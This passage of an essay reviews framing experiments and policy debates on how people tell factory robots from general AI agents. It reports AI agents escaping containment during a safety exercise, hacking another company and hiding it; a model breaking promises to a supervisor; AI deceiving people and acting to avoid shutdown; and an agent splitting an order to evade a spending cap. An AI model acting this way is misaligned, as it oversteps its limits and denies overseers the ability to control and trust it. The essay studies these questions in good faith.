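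In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed defining dangerous AI by what it can do. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders' office, presents the bill as a way to stop companies from building "machines humans cannot control". According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), the announcement referred to an incident in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the company Hugging Face to find answers for their assignment. The agents also tried to hide what they were doing. The bill's sponsors thus used an example of AI systems finding a forbidden way to finish a task, rather than a factory accident.

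*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill by Sanders and Casar, gives two definitions of artificial superintelligence. One covers any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The other covers a system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill, which has not become law, would ban both kinds of system and pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had set safety rules. MeriTalk reported that this regulator would be a cabinet-level agency.

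A welding robot meets neither definition, no matter how long it runs unattended. The bill separates industrial automation from general agents more clearly than the EU's definition of an AI system does, because it uses breadth of ability. It has trouble separating the agents it would ban from agents people already use.

The bill also covers systems with certain "precursor" traits. Common Dreams reported that it would prohibit programs that can subvert shutdown commands. The magazine Reason argued in November 2026 that the ban would criminalise today's AI. The bill's wording partly supports this criticism, because an agent with administrator access to its own server may be able to disable the program that stops it, even if it has never tried. The same agent could not do this without that access. A developer would need to know whether the law applies to the model, to the model with particular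 permissions, or to any version that somebody could easily create.

The "match or exceed" human performance standard is no easier to apply, because the summary sets no pass mark and does not specify whether to compare with an average person or an expert. A prosecutor could cite Claude Fable 5.2's score on the Remote Labor Index, and the developer could reply that the model still failed most of the projects. The phrase about easy modification widens the boundary further, since adding a second agent to check the first one's drafts can raise performance without changing the underlying model.

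Supporters could answer that the wide boundary is deliberate. The bill would pause advanced AI development anyway, so covering some current systems need not be a drafting mistake. Listing precursors also has a practical purpose, because it isn't safe to wait until a system can overthrow a government before deciding that building it was illegal. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations avoids this problem, because a developer can estimate the computation before training starts, but the number is only a rough guide to what the model will be able to do. A list of traits describes the danger more directly but is harder to apply in advance.

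In November, Casar made a narrower ban a priority for the next Congress, according to Reason. It would cover recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. The ban would target an activity rather than a general level of ability, but Congress would still have to decide how much of the research an AI system may do before it counts as building its successor.

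## Experiments that change a system's name or description

Lawmakers, pollsters and journalists can often choose between different words for the same machine, and framing experiments can show whether the choice matters. If people rate "robots" and "AI" differently, they evidently do not treat the two as one thing. Similar ratings are harder to interpret, because people may be confusing the two or may have ignored the name and judged the facts in front of them.

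### Which machines people put under each word

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe ran two experiments of this kind on the 2,000 Americans whose support for AI they also measured. In one, each person saw one of four terms without a definition ("artificial intelligence", "automation", "machine learning" or "robotics") and selected which of ten technologies use it. The technologies included Google Search, virtual assistants such as Siri, driverless cars and "industrial robots used in manufacturing".

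Answers differed by term for nine of the ten technologies, according to the survey's statistical *Appendix C*. The appendix uses an F statistic for each technology, which compares the variation between the four groups with the variation within them and is about 1 if the word makes no difference. F was 55.72 for industrial robots, the highest of the ten, and 1.05 for social robots. A large F partly reflects a large sample, though, and the word people saw accounted for only about 8% of the variation in whether they selected industrial robots.

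The F statistic does not show which words produced the difference, but the Center for the Governance of AI reports that 68% of the people who saw "robotics" selected industrial robots. For those who saw "AI", the centre lists virtual assistants, smart speakers, driverless cars, social robots and autonomous drones as majority choices, but not industrial robots. Americans therefore probably connected factory robots with robotics more than with AI. The centre counts all ten technologies as using AI or machine learning, so by its standard these people underestimated the use of AI. But a welding robot with a fixed program does not use AI, so for such robots their answers were more accurate than the centre's standard.

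These results count against the simplest version of the confusion claim. If the four words had meant the same to people, they would have selected industrial robots equally often under each. Careless answers probably made the difference look smaller than it was. Nearly a third of the "robotics" group didn't select industrial robots, even though that answer contains the word "robots", and people who rushed through the survey selected fewer items.

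But the result counts only partly against the claim, because it concerns which products a word covers, not what people believe about those products. Someone can know that a welding robot is not AI and still assume that an AI agent is just as easy to stop. None of the ten technologies was a general agent, either. The choice of word also made the least difference for social robots, driverless cars and drones, which move among people with nobody at the controls. If people do confuse industrial automation with general agents, they are likely to do so with machines that share features of both.

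Zhang and Dafoe's other experiment, on careful management, included a third version of the statement that named both AI and robots. Average agreement was 1.49 for AI and 1.40 for robots, apparently on a scale from −2 (totally disagree) to +2 (totally agree), and the differences among the three versions could be due to chance. This is weak evidence that people judge the two alike, because 52% of all respondents chose the strongest answer available, so many of them had no way to express more concern about AI than about robots.

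### "Robot", "computer" and "artificial intelligence"

*Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues, 2022) asked more specific questions about what people associate with each name. Each of 397 people, most of them in the UK, saw one of ten terms and no description of any system. They then rated statements about it from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The human-likeness scale included "has intentions" and "has free will". The table gives the average ratings for four of the terms.

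| Term | Human-likeness | Complexity | Controllability | Familiarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 2.39 | 3.76 | 3.52 | 2.98 |
| Automated system | 1.82 | 3.19 | 3.64 | 3.46 |
| Robot | 1.90 | 3.82 | 3.93 | 2.54 |
| Computer | 1.65 | 3.25 | 4.22 | 4.34 |

People saw "artificial intelligence" as more human-like and more complex than an "automated system". The difference in complexity is large, with a Cohen's d of about 0.8. But the average rating of 2.39 is below the middle of the scale, so on average people disagreed that AI has a mind of its own.

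Ratings of controllability for "artificial intelligence" and "automated system" differed by 0.12 points (a d of about 0.2), which was not statistically significant. This doesn't show that people consider the two equally controllable, because with about 40 people per term, the data are compatible with anything from a slight advantage for AI to a 0.4-point advantage for the automated system, which would be a moderate effect.

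"Robot" scored significantly higher than "artificial intelligence" on controllability, with a d of about 0.6. This result is the most relevant to the comforting belief that an AI system is a machine that people can just switch off. If people carried that belief over from robots to AI in full, the two scores would match. They may carry some of it over, since AI's score of 3.52 is still on the "controllable" side of the scale, but people who had formed separate opinions of robots and AI could give the same scores. The result also needs to be replicated, because Langer and colleagues compared AI with nine other terms on six properties, and among 54 comparisons a few will look significant by chance.

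It is unclear why "robot" sounds more controllable. People had a clearer picture or shape in mind for a robot than for AI, and perhaps it is easier to imagine stopping something with a body and a fixed location than an office agent, which has neither. Familiarity cannot be the reason, because people found robots less familiar than AI.

The controllability scale originally had a third statement, that the system "acts independently". Langer and colleagues dropped it on statistical grounds, because people's answers to it did not fit well with their answers to the other two, which concerned human control. Dropping it also makes sense because independence and controllability are different properties. The box-stacking arm runs all night by itself and stops when somebody presses the button, so a person could reasonably call it both independent and controllable.

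Wording also affects how anxious people feel. *Effect of wordings on public perception toward Artificial Intelligence* collected words related to AI from 705 people and found that the wording affected the anxiety of 552 others. People viewed computers more favourably than robots or "new technologies". Taken with the controllability ratings, this suggests that "computer" is the most reassuring of the common names. "Robot" seems to suggest a machine that is controllable but not especially welcome. Someone who hears an AI agent described as a robot might therefore worry less about losing control of it but feel more uneasy about having it around.

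### The same factory decision under six names

A name has the most influence when people know nothing else about a system. Langer and colleagues also had their 397 participants compare each system with a human on 13 tasks, such as predicting the weather, identifying faces and diagnosing mental illness. None of the other nine terms produced ratings significantly different from those for "artificial intelligence". The task made a large difference, with face identification scoring 1.7 points higher than diagnosing mental illness on a five-point scale. The researchers suggest that comparing a system with a human may lead people to think of it simply as "not a human", whatever its name.

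They then ran a second study with 622 people, using vignettes that another researcher, Min Kyung Lee, had written for an earlier experiment. In one, a factory system assigns employees to check machine parts before they fail, using data on how often each part has broken down, and sends a worker called Chris to maintain one of them. In the other, a system evaluates Chris's work at a call centre by analysing the content and tone of his calls. Both vignettes stated that the system decides "autonomously without human intervention". Participants rated how much they trusted the system to do the job well, from 1 to 7.

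| Decision-maker | Trust in the factory | Trust in the call centre |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 4.94 | 2.48 |
| Automated system | 4.86 | 2.77 |
| Robot | 5.14 | 3.04 |
| Computer program | 5.28 | 2.66 |
| Algorithm | 4.73 | 3.06 |
| Sophisticated statistical model | 4.60 | 3.67 |
| Human manager | 5.38 | 4.61 |

Renaming the factory's "automated system" as "artificial intelligence" changed trust by 0.08 points. Moving the AI from the factory to the call centre reduced trust by 2.46 points. What the system was deciding evidently affected people's trust far more than its name did. This was the right response, because every name in the table referred to the same system.

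Names still had some effect in the call centre, where people trusted a "robot", an "algorithm" and especially a "sophisticated statistical model" significantly more than "artificial intelligence". Langer and colleagues tentatively suggest that people look harder for clues when a machine does something they find objectionable. If so, a name could matter more for a general agent with unfamiliar abilities than for a machine that schedules maintenance.

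In the factory, people trusted the human manager significantly more than "artificial intelligence" or an "automated system", but not significantly more than a "robot" or a "computer program". Two teams running the same experiment with different names for the system could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether people mind a machine assigning the work.

The vignettes are a limited test of whether confusing industrial automation with general AI agents distorts reasoning about risk, because they measured trust rather than perceived danger. The factory system is also narrow, with a single task and a known source of data, so equal trust in "AI" and an "automated system" may show only that people understood the description. A vignette about an agent that could also order parts, write to suppliers and rewrite its own schedule would leave more room for the name to affect people's answers.

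### An assistant that chooses new goals

Changing the description instead of the name tests whether people respond to a system's properties. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 2,702 US adults in total. All participants read about Corion, an invented "smart artificial assistant" that does calculations, solves problems, and finds and summarises information. The experiments varied Corion's autonomy, its sentience (the ability to sense and feel), or both.

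The non-autonomous Corion could never turn itself on, so when a breeze cooled the room, it stayed off until somebody needed a calculation. The autonomous Corion could turn itself on at any time. When the breeze came, it did, then dropped its goal of doing calculations and decided to read about wind and heat instead. All participants then read that Corion's boss had blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime, and they rated statements such as "Robots/AIs may be harmful to future generations of people" from 1 to 7.

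Three of the experiments varied autonomy, and in each one greater autonomy slightly raised perceived harm. The table gives Cohen's d, which for the two larger experiments was converted from the published F statistics.

| Experiment | Participants | Effect of autonomy on perceived harm | Effect of autonomy on support for bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy only | 254 | 0.28 | 0.12, not significant |
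| Autonomy and sentience, with those labels | 741 | about 0.24 | Not significant |
| Autonomy and sentience, without labels | 1,451 | about 0.11 | Not significant |

The effect was smallest in the largest experiment (d = 0.11). A person picked at random from the group that read about an autonomous assistant has about a 53% chance of seeing more harm in AI than one picked from the other group, where 50% would mean no difference. Participants had clearly noticed the description, since the average rating of Corion's autonomy rose from 12 to 75 out of 100 in the 254-person experiment.

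Pauketat and colleagues also report an average effect of about 0.7 for autonomy. This average combines every outcome, including how much of a mind people thought Corion had and whether they noticed its autonomy, so it would be a mistake to quote it as the effect of autonomy on fear.

Two features of the harm scale could explain why the effects were so small. Its questions were about "robots/AIs" in general, not Corion, so a person could consider Corion dangerous without changing their opinion of other robots and AIs. It also put robots and AI in the same phrase. The small rise shows that reading about one office assistant can slightly change people's view of a category that includes factory robots, which is the kind of transfer the confusion claim describes. But the combined scale doesn't show whether people became more worried about robots, AI systems or both.

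Support for bans did not rise in any of the three experiments, and the largest was big enough to detect even a fairly small effect. But the ban statements concerned developments such as AI-enhanced humans and sentient AI, and somebody alarmed by an assistant that switches itself on has little reason to want a ban on enhanced humans. Pauketat and colleagues cite an earlier study in which describing a robot as autonomous increased support for halting robotics research, a policy much closer to the machine described. A fair test for general agents would measure support for rules that apply to them, such as compulsory approval for purchases.

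The experiments also cannot isolate the effect of autonomy in the sense of acting without human direction or approval. An assistant that abandons calculations to study the wind has chosen a new goal, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel place at the top of their scale of goal complexity, not autonomy. An assistant that can turn itself on at any time also gives people an obvious reason to doubt that they can keep it off. Either feature could have caused the extra concern. Generality did not vary, since both versions of Corion had the same general office skills.

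Pauketat's team based this definition of autonomy on a preliminary study in which 100 people ranked the abilities they associated with the word. The core set included free will, independence from others and changing one's own goals. ISO's definition is very different. An engineer who calls a palletising arm "autonomous" means only that nobody has to steer it, but a listener may think that it has a will of its own. This double meaning alone could plausibly lead to misplaced fear of industrial automation.

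In the 254-person experiment, describing Corion as autonomous also made people think it was more sentient (d = 1.30), so they may have feared the feelings they attributed to it rather than its independence. Two experiments that described autonomy and sentience separately make this less likely, because in both, autonomy affected perceived harm but sentience did not. Describing sentience raised support for bans in one experiment, lowered it in another and had no effect in the largest, so a single result from a study of this kind deserves little weight.

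### The same facts in human-like words

Critics of AI journalism often object that phrases such as "the model thinks" lead readers to expect a humanlike mind. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether such phrases change opinions when the facts stay the same. They edited published articles about language models and recommendation systems (software that suggests films or products) into two versions. One version stated that nobody understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", and the other stated that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them".

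The editors changed verbs that people associate with humans, and whether a sentence presented the AI as an agent or as a tool that somebody uses. For example, "AI is crafting content" became "AI is being used to produce content". Participants answered questions before and after reading seven or eight pages. The final sample was 815 people who had no background in computer science and had passed a reading test. Of these, 97 read a different set of articles, about the dangers of AI.

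The researchers analysed the answers with Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. A Bayes factor of 5 in favour of no effect means the data are five times as probable if the wording makes no difference as they are if it does. Bayes factors can provide evidence that there is little or no effect, whereas a non-significant result in a conventional test means only that no effect was detected.

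When Hou and colleagues combined the two technologies, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of 13 outcomes, including fear that humans will lose control of AI. The evidence was inconclusive on the remaining outcome, whether AI will match human teachers. They cite a 2024 experiment by Inie and colleagues, which similarly found that anthropomorphic language did not affect trust in AI products overall.

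This is good evidence that a few human-like verbs do little to change people's opinions in one sitting. The evidence on loss of control is weaker than the combined result suggests, because the result was inconclusive for the articles about language models, which are much closer to general agents than a film recommender is. The articles about danger made people markedly more negative about AI's effect on society and less confident in safety testing, so a single reading can change minds, but they had no clear effect on fear of losing control. Either that fear is hard to shift or the questions, which differed before and after the reading, were not sensitive enough to detect a change.

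In these articles, the AI was an "agent" only in the grammatical sense, as the subject of a verb. Readers who see that a language model "crafts content" do not learn from this that the model can spend money or find another way when someone blocks it. The experiment shows that people can ignore the grammar of a description, but it does not show how they would respond to those abilities.

### Good and bad news about factory robots

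Much less research of this kind concerns industrial machines. In *Media Framing Moderates Risk-Benefit Perceptions and Value Tradeoffs in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Brauner, Glawe and Ziefle (2026) showed each of 1,151 people in Germany one of six mock newspaper articles about robots that work alongside people in factories. The sample matched the country's working population in age and gender. Each article was either positive or negative and covered safety, job security or workers' autonomy. Participants then rated the risks, benefits and overall value of such robots in general.

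The positive and negative articles produced small but statistically significant differences on all three ratings. Overall value averaged 60.0% after a positive article and 56.8% after a negative one (d of about 0.16). Perceived benefits were two percentage points higher after positive articles. The clearest effect was on perceived risk, which was higher after negative articles. The article's topic had no significant effect on the three ratings taken together (p = 0.063), but the effect of positive or negative articles on perceived risk varied by topic.

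The positive and negative articles made different factual claims, unlike the edited articles about language models. A positive one might report that serious injuries would fall by 30%, and a negative one that they would rise by 30%. A reader who believes the negative article ought to see more risk. The experiment therefore shows that people update their views of factory robots when they read news about them, though the small size of the update is a little surprising. Perhaps they discount a single article or already have firm opinions of robots.

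Bad news also changed how people weighed risks and benefits. After a negative article, people who saw high risks gave less weight to the robots' benefits. After a positive one, people seemed to weigh the two independently. A frightening story about a factory robot could therefore affect people's overall opinion by more than the change in perceived risk alone. The evidence for this difference is modest, since a direct comparison of the two groups gave p = 0.023.

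In this study, "autonomy" meant how much control workers keep over their own jobs, so its lack of a distinctive effect isn't evidence about how people react to autonomous machines. Brauner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment, by Biermann, Brauner and Ziefle, that is closer to the confusion claim. It varied a robot's appearance and whether it worked in a factory or in care. People trusted a functional-looking factory robot most, and a humanlike appearance made much more difference in care than in the factory. The factory setting seems to have reassured people, which raises the question of whether it would also reassure them somewhat about an AI agent.

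### Separating autonomy, generality and goals

None of these experiments varies autonomy, generality and goal-directedness separately. A study by Stein and colleagues, which Pauketat's team cites, comes closest in method because it separates a system's mind from its body. People found a complex AI eerie whether or not it had a human body, but found a simple algorithm eerie only when it had one. This suggests that people can respond to abilities and appearance separately when an experiment varies the two independently.

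A similar design could separate the three properties. Participants would read about a system that manages maintenance in a factory, with one sentence for each property in either a lower or a higher version:

| Property | Lower version | Higher version |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | It asks a manager to approve every change. | It makes changes without asking. |
| Generality | It only schedules maintenance. | It also handles purchasing, staffing and customer email. |
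| Goal-directedness | If its usual method fails, it stops and reports a fault. | If its usual method fails, it looks for another way to meet its target. |

Combining high and low levels of the three properties gives eight descriptions. The one with high autonomy and everything else low is close to a conventional factory controller, while the one with low autonomy and everything else high resembles the office agent whose manager signs each contract. Every participant would read a sentence on all three properties, so researchers could estimate the effect of each while the others stayed balanced. They would have to keep the system's power to do damage as constant as possible, for instance by giving every version the same spending limit. Otherwise, a system with more tasks would also have more money to lose.

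Half the participants would see a system called an "automated system", and half would see the same system called an "AI agent". Some in each group should see only the name, with no description. Suppose these people rate the danger of the automated system at 3.4 and of the AI agent at 4.2. If a full description reduces the gap from 0.8 to 0.1, people had been using the name to guess the system's abilities, which is sensible. If the gap stays at 0.8, the name is making people more or less worried in a way that the stated facts do not explain.

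Testing whether people reason from factory robots to agents would require another experiment. A random half of the participants could first read about the box-stacking arm and its emergency button, while the others read an equally long text about the factory's canteen. All of them would then rate how easily people could control the agent. Higher ratings from those who had read about the arm would be direct evidence that beliefs about the arm had carried over to the agent.

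Some questions need correct answers, so that the experiment can show whether a belief carried over from industrial automation is also wrong. Participants could read that the system emailed an order to a supplier at eleven and that the manager switched the system off at noon, and then say whether the supplier still has the order. Anyone who answers no has applied a rule that works for a robot arm to a system where it fails. A careful reader can work out the answer to this question, unlike the long-run risk from general agents.

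The sample would have to be large. The usual formula for comparing two equal groups, with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the conventional level of significance, is

N = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²,

where N is the total number of participants. An effect of 0.2 requires 784 people, and one of 0.11, the size that autonomy had on perceived harm in the largest Corion experiment, requires about 2,600. Because everyone reads about all three properties, the same people serve for each comparison. Testing whether a description shrinks the effect of a name is more demanding. To detect a change of 0.2 in that effect takes about four times as many people as detecting an effect of 0.2, or 3,136.

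The researchers would also need to test more than one setting, because trust differed much more between the factory and the call centre than between names. They should also recruit some people who work with industrial robots. Random assignment can show how reading about a robot arm affects what people unfamiliar with such machines think of an AI agent. But a welder who has worked beside a robot arm for twenty years may learn less from the description and apply more of their own experience with robots to the agent.

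## Tests of messages meant to correct the confusion

People who write messages about AI may want readers to understand it better, worry more or less about it, or take action, such as signing a petition. A message can achieve one of these aims and fail at the others. A poster that reads "Stop the robots before it's too late" might frighten people and persuade them to sign a petition, but anyone who confuses robot arms with AI agents would still confuse them.

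Understanding can also improve without changing the overall level of concern. Suppose people rate the danger of a robot arm and an AI agent at 4 out of 7 each, and a good explanation lowers the arm's rating to 3 and raises the agent's to 5. A pollster who asked only about "robots and AI" would probably record a 4 both times and conclude that the explanation had no effect. The best-known message tests do not ask about the two separately, and several come from advocacy organisations.

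### Defining AI as a way of finding patterns

The FrameWorks Institute, a US think tank that advises campaign groups on wording, wants people to see biased AI as a matter of social justice and to support regulation. Its *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) recommends first defining AI as a computer process that finds patterns in large amounts of data. The advice draws on interviews, focus groups and surveys with more than 8,000 Americans, most of them in three large survey experiments.

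To choose a definition, the FrameWorks Institute recruited 250 people online for a pilot survey. Participants rated nine statements, such as "AI can develop a consciousness", from 1 to 7. Each person then read one of five definitions, chosen at random, and rated the statements again.

| Definition | What AI does | What AI lacks | Among the two most effective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Identifies patterns in data, as a "computer process" | Not mentioned | Yes |
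| 2 | Makes connections in data, as a "computer process" | Not mentioned | No |
| 3 | Processes data and identifies patterns | Not mentioned | No |
| 4 | Processes data and identifies patterns | A human ability to make meaning or predictions | No |
| 5 | Processes data and identifies patterns | Human awareness or consciousness | Yes |

After reading a definition, 21% of participants, or about 52 people, said their understanding of AI had changed. Definitions 1 and 5 were the most effective at teaching people that AI detects patterns, and they made people focus less on AI as sentient or conscious.

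Answers to the nine statements improved on average, but no group answered twice without reading a definition, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from seeing the questions again or guessing what the researchers wanted. One of the nine statements was "AI is designed to search for patterns in data", and most of the definitions participants had just read contained the answer. With about 50 people per definition, it is also uncertain which two definitions were best.

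The three larger surveys, of 1,557, 2,931 and 3,379 people, included groups that read nothing. In the last, two messages explained that people choose an AI system's data, test it and use its results. They reduced agreement with the claim that AI doesn't need humans by 4.4% and 6.2%. The claim is wrong in the sense that no AI system builds or maintains itself entirely alone. But a business agent may answer an email at night with nobody involved, and a reader who has learned that AI "needs humans" might not expect this.

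In interviews and focus groups, some participants initially said that AI thinks for itself and could one day take over. Learning that AI is not conscious seemed to reassure them, which the FrameWorks Institute counts as a success. But a lack of consciousness does not make AI safe. The version of o3 that broke its promises to a supervisor did not need to be conscious to do so, and neither would an office agent that hid bad news from its manager. A message can therefore correct anthropomorphism while strengthening the comforting belief that a machine without feelings must be easy to control.

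The definition accurately describes how a language model comes to work, since training does find patterns in text. But it leaves out what an agent can do with the result, just as calling a car "a device for burning petrol" leaves out that it can hit a pedestrian. It doesn't mention autonomy, generality or goals, and it fits a spam filter as well as it fits the office agent.

The FrameWorks Institute's toolkit *Communicating the Social Implications of AI* (August 2026) improves on this slightly by adding to its definition that AI uses patterns to "make predictions or support decisions". But "support" still suggests that a person makes the decision. The toolkit also advises against describing AI as if it had "its own intentions, motivations, or agency", and against metaphors in which it "decides" on its own. A factory that followed this advice strictly would struggle to explain to staff that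 its agent chooses which suppliers to write to.

FrameWorks has a reasonable defence, because it designed the definition to introduce a conversation about bias and acknowledges that the definition omits technical detail. Its main examples are programs that predict crime, score families for child welfare agencies or decide who gets extra medical care. "Finding patterns in data" describes those programs well, and drawing attention to the people who use them helps hold somebody responsible. The survey messages mentioned spam filters, fraud alerts and ChatGPT, but no agent that could spend money. The tests therefore cannot show whether the definition makes people underestimate agents, though its wording gives reason to suspect it might.

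### Which warnings make people want to act

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues looked for warnings that would mobilise people. They work for the Seismic Foundation, Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, and they consider extinction a real danger. They hope public pressure over more familiar harms will lead to rules, such as independent audits and testing before release, that also reduce the risk of catastrophe.

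A survey of 1,063 people in the US on 20 and 21 October 2025 tested 18 short messages on six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and respondents picked the ones that would make them most and least likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Each person answered 15 questions and so saw each message about three times on average.

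Jobs and children were the strongest themes, and existential risk was the weakest. It came last or second to last in most demographic groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

This method forces people to choose, so they can't call every message persuasive. But some theme has to come last, even if all 18 messages would have made people sign. Existential risk moved people less than the alternatives, but it may still have moved them. Each theme also had only three messages, so a single one could matter a lot. One line about an AI therapist that made its user doubt reality lowered the result for the whole mental health theme.

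Choosing a message in a survey is much easier than acting on it. In the researchers' focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected political action with the risk to their own job. Many thought it was up to them to retrain.

People can also rank AI issues differently by concern than by willingness to act. *Study Report*, an article by Travis M. for the website Clearer Thinking, describes a survey from the same month in which 403 Americans rated their concern about 16 AI issues. Misinformation, scams and authoritarian control ranked highest, and jobs ranked fourth. The comparison is imperfect because the two lists of issues differed, but neither ranking can substitute for the other.

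The theme test did not measure understanding. Jobs are also the subject on which people most easily confuse industrial automation with general agents, because both can replace workers. Somebody who signs a petition against AI taking jobs may be thinking of a palletising robot, in which case the campaign has gained a signature without correcting the confusion.

### Whether catastrophic headlines crowd out present harms

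Critics often say that warnings about extinction from AI distract people from harms AI already causes. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments that tested this claim with 10,800 people in the US and UK between February and June 2024. The researchers randomly assigned participants to read five headlines with opening lines about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits. A fourth group saw no headlines. ChatGPT rewrote real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in writing style would not affect the results.

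The catastrophic headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 points in the third. The next table shows how the same headlines affected ratings of present harms, such as bias, misinformation and job losses.

| Rating of present harms | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
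| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | Not measured | +0.12 |
| Their likelihood (1 to 10) | Not measured | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Their impact if they happen (1 to 10) | Not measured | −0.42 | +0.11 |

After the researchers corrected for testing many hypotheses, only the first rise, of 0.18, was clearly significant. The fall of 0.42 narrowly missed the usual threshold, with an adjusted p-value of 0.051. If distraction were strong, the third and largest experiment should have found a similar fall, but its published figures are compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4.

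The title therefore slightly overstates the results, but the experiments are evidence against a large distraction effect. People also continued to rate AI as both more capable of causing present harms than catastrophe and more likely to cause them. Gilardi concluded that public discussion "shouldn't be 'either-or'", according to the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*.

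These findings are compatible with the theme test, because headlines about extinction can make people more worried about it even if a message about their children is more likely to make them call a politician. Neither result shows whether people understood what kind of system could cause extinction.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, notes that the Zurich result leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Money and working hours are limited, though worry may not be. A reader can worry about both an AI agent and a missing padlock, but a safety inspector may have time to investigate only one. The experiments also included no questions about accidents with industrial machines.

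### Anthony Aguirre's three circles

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, names a dangerous combination of traits instead of warning about "AI" in general. He draws three overlapping circles for autonomy, generality and intelligence (competence at mental tasks), and places the greatest power and risk where all three overlap. He argues that governments should stop companies from building systems that combine all three at or above top human level. He also wants developers of the most dangerous combinations to be strictly liable for harm, meaning a victim would not have to prove negligence.

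In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of *Keep The Future Human* on safer alternatives, Aguirre gives one example each of an autonomous, a general and a highly capable system. A bot that bids in auctions is autonomous but neither general nor very capable. A small language model is general, and AlphaGo is highly capable at one game. Systems with two of these properties are more useful but riskier.

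The diagram works well for the two systems in the factory. The box-stacking arm belongs only in the autonomy circle, so running all night is no reason to fear it will rebel. The office agent is fairly general and competent, but it needs a signature for every contract. If the manager waived the signatures, the agent would move towards the centre without any change to its software. The words "robot" and "AI" don't convey that difference.

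None of the diagram's circles stands for goal-directedness. Two purchasing agents could be equally independent, general and competent, and so occupy the same place on the diagram, even if one stops at its spending cap and the other splits the order in two to get around the cap. Aguirre sometimes includes goals under autonomy, which he described in an interview with TWiT as the ability to pursue goals independently. This hides the distinction between independence and goal-directedness, which matters for control. Many people also already associate "autonomous" with free will.

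The diagram also leaves out physical power. A welding robot is far from the diagram's centre but can still kill someone, so a reader who assumed that everything outside the overlap was safe would be wrong. Aguirre anticipates this mistake by comparing a tool to a chainsaw and uncontrolled AI to a pet tiger. The comparison usefully supplements the diagram, which does not show that a controllable machine can still be deadly.

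No published study appears to test whether the diagram helps people tell one system from another. The closest evidence is Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 US adults for Aguirre's institute. Respondents read about "Expert-level AI", which could "independently pursue complex goals" and match skilled experts across many tasks. After reading this, 56% thought that nobody should ever develop it, or that developers should first confirm they could control it and make it safe. But everyone read the same description, which also mentioned a controversy and "significant risks". The survey cannot show how people would have reacted to a system with only one or two of the properties, or whether they understood the combination.

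The same survey included a quiz on what AI can already do. Just under half of respondents correctly judged AI's ability to deceive humans, and fewer knew that it can act to avoid being shut down. The FrameWorks pilot scored the belief that AI is "completely autonomous and doesn't need humans to function" as a misconception. Both answers can be right, since a system may depend on people for electricity and still act to prevent them from switching it off. But a message that improves scores on one of these tests could lower them on the other, so readers need to see the questions to interpret a claim that a message improved "understanding".

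Bryson Gillette also found that people with high quiz scores were more worried: 72% saw AI pursuing its goals in harmful ways as a good reason not to develop expert-level systems, compared with 56% of low scorers. This link may be partly due to the quiz itself, because anyone inclined to believe bad things about AI would get the questions on deception and shutdown right. Travis M. found no relationship between concern and how much people said they knew about AI. This evidence is also weak, because people are poor judges of their own knowledge, but together these results give little reason to assume that better understanding will always raise concern.

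### A vague warning rewritten

A typical vague warning might read, "AI and robots are becoming more autonomous, and humans could lose control of them." A more precise version needs two statements, each specifying what the system may decide, how widely it can act, what goal it pursues and what stops it. The following pair is an untested example.

For a factory robot:

> The robot arm at the end of the line stacks boxes. It can choose only which free place on the pallet to fill next, and it cannot reach beyond its fence. It repeats a program an engineer wrote and halts when a box jams. The red button stops it. But the arm cannot tell a person from a box, so anyone who goes inside the fence must first lock the power off.

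For a general agent:

> The company has given an AI agent the goal of cutting costs by a tenth. The agent may decide which suppliers to write to, what to order and when machines run, and it can act wherever its email, purchasing and scheduling accounts allow. If one way of saving money fails, it tries another. A manager must sign every contract. An administrator can close the agent's accounts, but somebody has to notice a problem first, and closing them will not recall an email or cancel an order.

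The robot statement removes the idea of rebellion without suggesting that the machine is harmless. The agent statement uses "decide", which FrameWorks would discourage, but it begins with the company that set the goal. A single message can therefore convey both human responsibility and the agent's freedom to choose its own steps.

Neither statement mentions extinction. Someone who fears much more capable agents could fairly object that an unwanted order for cardboard makes the danger look trivial. A warning about those agents would need different facts, such as evidence that a particular system had deceived its overseers or bypassed a limit. It would also have to distinguish what testers have observed from what people predict.

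### Whether precision loses the audience

One obvious objection is that nobody will read the two statements, which together are more than ten times as long as the vague warning and ask readers to keep two systems apart. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, give some reason to expect difficulty. They interviewed 57 AI professionals and analysed millions of newspaper articles and social media posts. They found that one of the main disputes was whether AI is a passive tool or something closer to a humanlike "digital mind". They warn that nuanced positions are hard to promote when people default to a familiar frame. The office agent fits neither frame well, so readers may treat it as one or the other.

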